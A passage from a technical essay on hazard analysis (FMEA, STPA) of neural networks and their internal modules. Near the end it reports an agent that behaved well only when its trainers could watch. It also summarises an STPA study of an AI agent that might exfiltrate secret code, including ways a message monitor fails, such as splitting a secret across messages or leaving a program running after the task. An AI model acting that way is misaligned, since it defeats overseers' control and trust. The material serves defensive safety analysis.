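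The effect of removing an expert also changed with the prompt. A few "super experts" in each model occasionally produce extremely large outputs, which influence how later layers distribute their attention. Removing all three from Qwen3 left seven of eight versions unable to give usable answers, but the version with 100 learned input tokens retained some ability. Removing the two in gpt-oss lowered the score of one prompt-tuned version from 0.784 to 0.726, but changed the scores of two prefix-tuned versions by less than 0.01 because their learned prompts had already suppressed the extreme outputs. A severity rating from one version could therefore be wrong for another, even though the experts' weights are the same in both.

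### When to redo the worksheet

These results suggest different amounts of work after different changes. The table assumes that the original analysis identified a module and its function correctly.

| Change | Effect on the boundary | What the analyst should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New clustering run or selection rule | Clusters and committees may change | Check membership; write new rows if it differs |
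| Different number of active experts | Experts keep their addresses; committees may not | Committee rows, operating modes and effects |
| Different inference software | None for experts | Compare routing on the same inputs; recheck effects if it differs |
| New instruction, learned prompt or type of input | None for experts | Operating modes, effects, severity and detection |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None for experts; clusters may change | Every function and effect |
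| Later preference training | None for experts; clusters may change | Sample tests, then affected rows |
| Training again from a new random start | No labels carry over | The whole worksheet, unless matching and new tests support reusing rows |

The lighter check after preference training is based on neuron importance in OLMoE and Instella. Even a small update could change a rare behavior that matters for safety, so an analyst should repeat the tests for the most severe failures after any change to the weights. To make those tests repeatable, the identification column would have to record the expert's layer and number, the model version, the software, the number of active experts and the prompt.

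## Whether the modules found so far can fill a worksheet row

Engineers have already published hazard analyses of systems that contain neural networks. In nearly all of them, the whole network is a single item.

### Networks as single items in published analyses

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied FMEA to a hospital workflow in which a network helps physicians find tumors in scans. Their items are steps: producing the scan, running the network, and interpreting the result to choose a treatment. They score each cause of failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs ($O$), how severe its effect is ($S$) and how hard it is to detect ($D$). The product $O \cdot S \cdot D$ is the *risk priority number*. For the network itself they list one failure mode, a faulty prediction, with three causes:

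| Cause | O | S | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The scores are illustrative, and Mercolli and colleagues doubt whether multiplying three subjective numbers is meaningful. Still, "non-robust model" accounts for most of the risk, and the row doesn't identify which part of the model is at fault or which scans would expose the fault. The main remedy is therefore outside the network. If physicians reliably caught its errors and $D$ fell from 10 to 2, the risk priority number would fall to 48.

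Based on the severity scores, one failure mode also seems too few. A hardware failure mostly delays treatment, while a missed tumor can lead to the wrong treatment. Separate rows for "no prediction" and "wrong prediction" would distinguish these effects without requiring any knowledge of the network's interior.

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller did a similar analysis of a rover that brakes for pedestrians. He used a component fault tree, which starts from a hazard such as a collision and works back through the components that could contribute to it. Each component of the physical architecture, from sensor to actuator, has its own element in the tree. The network that detects pedestrians is part of the perception component, and its layers and neurons have no elements of their own. Zeller says safety assurance is hard partly because AI is difficult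 to divide into functional blocks that people can understand. He also had no method yet for assigning probabilities to a network's weaknesses.

### What the road-vehicle standard requires

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the existing vehicle safety standards to AI. Its safety analysis focuses on *insufficiencies*, cases where a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The engineering software company Ansys says FMEA is one of the applicable techniques.

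In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) restates the standard's requirement that developers analyze the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. Developers could therefore analyze only the outputs if nobody can identify useful elements. The standard also has an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, but the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirement.

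Hawkins uses a traffic sign detector as an example and divides its job into cleaning up the image, drawing boxes around objects and classifying what is in each box. But a single network does both the drawing and the classifying, so he writes the safety requirements for that network as a whole.

Process FMEA does not require dividing the network into parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* includes it for the training process, where the items are training steps, as in Torc's pipeline.

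### A proposal to split a perception network

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, wanted smaller items. They proposed cutting a trained perception network wherever an intermediate output has a meaning that people can name. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Find out which concepts the network has learned.
2. Prune most of the connections.
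3. Identify which part of the network computes the concepts and which part uses them.
4. Split the network there.
5. Test the pieces, and retrain them if necessary.
6. Assess the safety of each piece separately.

Their experiment covers only the search for concepts. They took a network that classified 15 kinds of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy and trained a small detector on the output of its third convolutional layer to find the digits on speed limit signs. For the digit 3, they compared the area the detector marked with the area the digit actually covered. The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area, so a perfect match scores 1. Their best training method averaged 0.47.

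If the split worked, "reports which digits are on the sign, and where" would be a good function entry. A missed 3 and a 3 mistaken for an 8 would be separate failure modes, and a monitor could check the digits before the rest of the network used them. But a detector trained on a layer shows only that the layer contains information about the digit. The later layers may not use that information, or may also use other information that crosses the split. To test the split, someone would have to pass only the digits and their positions across it and measure how much accuracy the network lost.

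### Failure modes of language models

Recent analyses of language models don't divide the model into parts either. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models, such as calling the wrong tool or drifting off course over many steps of reasoning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) presents an "AI-FMEA" with twelve failure modes, including unsupported statements, overconfidence, corrupted memory and unsafe actions. It assigns each mode to one or more of four levels, from technical components up to networks of AI agents and their governance.

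The AI-FMEA has columns for failure mode, level, causes, detection signals and controls, but none for the item, its function or the effects. An analyst can use it as a checklist, like the standard table of valve failures, but it doesn't replace the worksheet. An ordinary FMEA derives the failure modes from the function, which gives some assurance that the list is complete, whereas a list compiled from experience has no such assurance. A small sign of this is that one list has fifteen entries and the other twelve.

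### Five trial rows

None of these analyses contains a row for a module inside a network. The table below attempts five, combining published measurements with inferences from them. The modules are:

- a weight cluster in the digit classifier that Hod and colleagues lesioned
- the "deer" cluster in Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network
- the OLMoE expert that closes LaTeX brackets, from *The Expert Strikes Back*
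- the 32 experts per layer that EMO needs for school mathematics
- the virology module in GRAM, Roland and colleagues' large-scale version of gradient routing

Severity depends on where someone deploys the network, so the table leaves it out.

| Column | Weight cluster | Deer cluster | Bracket expert | EMO mathematics subset | Virology module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | List of neurons from one clustering run | Fixed block of neurons | Layer 15, expert 17 | List of experts, with the questions used to choose them | Named module in each feed-forward layer |
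| Function | Unknown | Recognizes deer, by an unknown feature | Closes LaTeX brackets | Helps solve school mathematics problems | Supplies virology terms and facts |
| Failure modes | Contributes nothing | Misses a deer; reports one wrongly | Leaves a bracket open; closes it too early | Contributes to a wrong answer | Supplies nothing, too little or wrong facts |
| Causes | Unknown | Possibly an unusual background | Router does not select it | Sample questions missed a necessary expert | Switched off; errors in the training text |
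| Operating mode | Any input | Photograph of a deer | LaTeX with an open bracket | Mathematics question | Virology text, module on |
| Local effect | Unknown | Unknown | Closing bracket loses probability | Unknown | Virology terms lose probability |
| End effect | Accuracy falls, on average slightly more than for a random group | Network misclassifies deer | Not measured | Not measured | Worse on virology, about the same on other text |
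| Detection | None known | None known | Typesetting program reports an error | Check on which experts are active; untested | Switch setting; test questions |
| Compensating provisions | Unknown | Unknown | Seven other experts process the same token | Shared expert and remaining experts | The core knows part of the subject |
| Where the row breaks | Function | Function | End effect | Failure mode and end effect | Wrong facts, which nobody has tested |

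The row for the weight cluster stops being informative almost immediately, at the failure mode. The entry there is "contributes nothing" only because researchers switched the cluster off, and any group of neurons could have the same entry.

"Recognizes deer" looks much better, but the network has four modules for ten classes, so this module probably does more than recognize deer. It is also unclear whether the module detects the animal or something that often appears with it, such as woodland. If it detects woodland, it may miss a deer on a beach and report one in a forest without deer. An analyst who doesn't know which feature the module uses can't predict when it will fail.

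The bracket expert has the clearest function of the five. It is also in OLMoE's last layer, so its output directly affects the scores of the next token, and there are no later layers to trace the failure through. The row still needs a measurement of how many brackets stay open without the expert. A researcher could get this fairly easily by masking the expert on a set of LaTeX documents, counting the unclosed brackets, and repeating the test with another expert that the router selected for the same tokens. The row would also need to cover whatever else the expert does, since an average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight.

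A more basic problem with EMO's mathematics subset is that the complete model solves only 12.0% of the problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, so a wrong answer is the normal result even when every expert works as trained. An analyst would have to define failure over many questions, for example as a score below 11% on a fixed set. The analyst could use that definition to compare versions, but not to establish that the subset failed on a particular question.

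The virology module comes closest to a complete row. Its developers chose its subject, built a switch for the module and measured what happens when it is off or only partly on. Because they built it to control access to hazardous knowledge, the worksheet should also include the opposite failure, in which the module is on for a user who should not have it. That failure could be the most severe in the table. It is easy to detect from the switch setting, and an analyst can list it without understanding how the module represents viruses.

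### Routing errors

An expert whose function nobody can state can still have rows for routing errors. In these rows, the item is the router. If its function were only to select the highest scores, it would never fail, for the same reason that a neuron never fails to compute its sum. A more useful function is to select the same experts as an approved reference run on the same input. The analyst can then compare two logs:

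| Column | Expert not selected | Expert wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Expert 40 is in the reference log but did not run | Expert 40 ran but is not in the reference log |
| Causes | Different arithmetic in the deployed software; near tie between experts | Same |
| Local effect | Layer output lacks the expert's contribution | Layer output includes a contribution that should be absent |
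| End effect | Measure by blocking the expert on the reference input | Measure by forcing the expert to run |
| Detection | Compare the logs | Compare the logs |
| Compensating provisions | Replay the recorded selection | Replay the recorded selection |

The two failure modes occur together in a model that always uses $k$ experts, because one expert can drop out only if another takes its place. In the earlier example with four experts, the router selected experts 1 and 2, and the layer's output was about (3.4, 1.7). If the router selects expert 4 instead of expert 2, and expert 4's output is (0, 4), the weights become 0.88 for expert 1 and 0.12 for expert 4, and the layer's output becomes about (0.9, 3.1). An analyst can calculate this local effect without knowing what the experts do.

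The comparison can detect departures from the reference run, but not poor selections within it. To find those, an analyst could count a selection as wrong if a different one would have predicted the next token better. OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts, so for each token, each layer has 448 ways to swap one selected expert for an unselected one. Testing them all would take a lot of compute for a whole text but would be practical for a few important tokens.

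### Designed and recovered functions

The virology module has the fullest row partly because someone chose its role before training. A function that researchers identify after training may serve just as well. Physicians diagnose kidney failure although nobody designed the kidney, and an engineer can work out what a part of an undocumented machine does and then write its specification.

A designed function isn't always more definite than a recovered one. The National Academies point out that developers decide how much training data a learned component needs and how varied the data must be. For many of the designed modules in the previous experiments, developers specified little else. Cloud and colleagues assigned the digits 5–9 to one part of an encoding, but without heavy penalties, a network trained only on those digits encoded a 3 equally well. Csordás and colleagues recovered a module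 from a trained LSTM, and this module added two particular numbers perfectly but did nothing for the other sum, so its function is the better worksheet entry.

It matters more that the analyst settles on the part's function before testing the part against it. If the analyst revises the description whenever the part does something unexpected, nothing the part does can count as a failure. Salomone and colleagues avoided this by naming their families of experts before measuring the effects of removing them.

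The description of a recovered function can also include the defect. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, so it fails on long lists. If an analyst recorded its function as "averages the signal for open brackets", the circuit would count as working perfectly on a long list even though the model closes the list wrongly. If the analyst instead recorded "determines whether the list needs one closing bracket or two", the same behavior would count as a failure. Research on the mechanism can suggest what a part is for, but the function column has to state what the rest of the system needs from it.

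The kidney comparison is also limited because doctors know what a healthy kidney does from examining many kidneys, whereas a recovered module may exist in only one set of weights. Unless retraining produces similar modules, each new model would need its own investigation.

### Whether one coarse row is enough

If internal rows are so hard to fill in, it may be better to treat the network as a black box. The military standard allows functional FMEA for this situation, and Mercolli and colleagues argue that a clinic can safely use a network regardless of how robust or interpretable it is, as long as the rest of the workflow compensates.

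Hawkins's requirements for a stop sign detector show how good a coarse analysis can be. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 meters, must have a probability above 99% per frame of not reporting a sign that isn't there, and must place each sign within 1.2 meters of its true position. Each requirement gives a failure mode with a numerical limit. Hawkins derives the requirements from the vehicle's braking distance, its speed and the number of frames needed for a decision, so each one connects to an effect on the road.

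Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single accuracy score that must be at least 0.90, but cautions that developers must justify this threshold against each requirement. Two detectors could have the same score even if one misses signs and the other reports signs that aren't there, so an analyst should keep three separate rows.

For this detector, the coarse rows are probably enough. None of the weight clusters or trained modules in image classifiers would add a failure mode that isn't already visible in the outputs. Finer rows are easier to justify when the output is hard to check. A user who asks a language model about an unfamiliar disease can't easily tell whether the answer is wrong, and "wrong answer" covers everything from a misspelling to a fatal dose. If the model had a virology module with a measured effect, the user could at least narrow down which answers to distrust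 when that module fails.

Coarse rows also leave the analyst with only external remedies, such as a second sensor or a human reviewer, though these are often the best ones. An internal row is worth the effort when it supports a monitor that catches errors the external checks miss. Studies of modules have not yet compared such monitors with external checks.

### Failures with a common cause

FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it can make two parts look like independent safeguards when one fault would disable both. Suppose that each of two parts fails with probability $p$, and that a fraction $c$ of those failures come from a cause that they share. The probability that both fail is roughly

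$$cp + (1-c)^2p^2$$

If $p$ is 1% and the parts share no causes, both fail about once in 10,000 cases. If 10% of their failures have a shared cause, both fail about eleven times as often.

Modules inside a network share many components. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two shared experts per layer process every token, so a fault in either could affect whatever the routed experts do. All of EMO's subject subsets include the same shared expert and attention layers. The few "super experts" that Aleksandrov and colleagues studied are more surprising because the router selects them like any other experts. Removing the three in Qwen3-30B-A3B disabled nearly all of the adapted versions. A worksheet with one row per subject would need those three experts in the causes column of most rows.

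The parts are connected through the running total, so an error that one part writes to it becomes an input to every later part. In the example with four experts, suppose that a fault in an earlier layer changes the hidden state from (2, 1) to (0.5, 2). The scores become 0.5, 2, 1.5 and −1.75, so the router selects experts 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, and expert 2 receives a different input. The worksheet would show failures in the rows for experts 1, 2 and 3, although none of them is faulty.

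Training is a common cause too. If the training text contains a false claim about a drug, several experts may learn it, and their agreement is no evidence that the claim is true. The same problem affects whole models that check each other's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities as if their failures were independent.

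The simplest fix is to give every shared part its own row and name it as a possible cause in the rows that depend on it. Mercolli and colleagues also add a fault tree, partly because it can reveal connections between steps that are hidden in the FMEA. Another option is *functional failure identification and propagation*, which Shefa and Topcu compare with FMEA. This method gives each function a set of possible states, such as healthy, degraded or lost, and simulates how combinations of faults spread.

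Failures are easy to simulate in a neural network because an analyst can switch off any combination of parts and run the model again, which would be dangerous in a gas plant. OLMoE has 523,776 pairs of experts, so the analyst would still have to choose which to test. It would be reasonable to choose pairs that share training data or are often selected together.

### Harm without a failed component

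A system can also cause harm when none of its components has failed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair, though no component appears to have failed on its own.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, show that even an accurate output can be hazardous. A lane-keeping network might correctly measure the distance to an old lane marking that roadworks have replaced. A drone might learn through trial and error to avoid collisions by banking left. But when another aircraft appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so the maneuver that earned the highest reward in training could cause a collision. Smith and colleagues therefore list the ways a learned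 component can contribute to a hazard, whether or not it fails, and intend the list for use alongside FMEA.

Misaligned behavior, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers wanted, can also occur without any part of the network malfunctioning. Cloud and colleagues' ordinary agent learned to avoid ghosts when its trainers could see them and to seek nearby ghosts when the trainers could not. Training rewarded that behavior, and every neuron worked as it had been trained to.

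If the function of the whole agent is to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost, seeking a ghost is a failure, and FMEA can record it and its effects in a coarse row. But an analysis that works upward from failed parts would never find this behavior, because no internal part deviates from its role. Understanding the modules better would not fix this, since a row for a perfectly understood "locates the ghost" module would show it working correctly while the agent headed for the ghost.

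### Analyzing control instead of parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the other end. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from a model in which accidents result from inadequate control, and a broken part is only one way for control to become inadequate. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarizes the method, which has four steps:

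1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command each process and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could bring those circumstances about.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies these steps to a language model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and can read and change its code. The loss to prevent is the agent sending secret code out of the company. The analysis assumes the agent might be trying to do this. It could help the company check for gaps in its safety case, the structured argument that the deployment is safe.

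In step 3, an analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The illustrative entries below are for a monitor that can block the agent's outgoing messages.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Monitor does not block a message that contains secret code |
| Given when it causes harm | Monitor blocks the agent's warning about a security fault |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Monitor blocks the message after it has left |
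| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Monitor stops checking when the task ends, but a program that the agent started keeps running |

Step 4 can then find causes that involve no failure. For example, the monitor might check each message separately, as its developers specified, while the secret is recognizable only across several messages. The remedy is a new requirement that the monitor consider messages together. This requirement is the same whatever the agent's motive, which is useful when nobody can establish the motive.

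STPA is laborious, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the effort it takes, rather than its value, as the main constraint on its use. Language models can do some of the work, but they then become part of the safety process and can introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such tools and found hazards that included an unlogged model call and a report released with unresolved validation errors. An ordinary STPA would have missed these hazards because its diagram shows the aircraft or the infusion pump but not the tool that analyzes it. It would also miss hazards in any communication channel that the analyst forgot to draw.

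STPA also produces no probabilities, so it can't show whether a missed message is more likely than a late one. In its diagram, a language model is usually a single controller, just as it is a single item in most FMEAs. STPA can specify what must surround the model, but it doesn't explain why the model would issue an unsafe command. A module with a reliable function could help by providing feedback from inside the controller. For example, if part of the agent consistently became active when the agent was handling secret code, the monitor could use that activity as a signal. The signal would need the same evidence of function and stability as a worksheet row.
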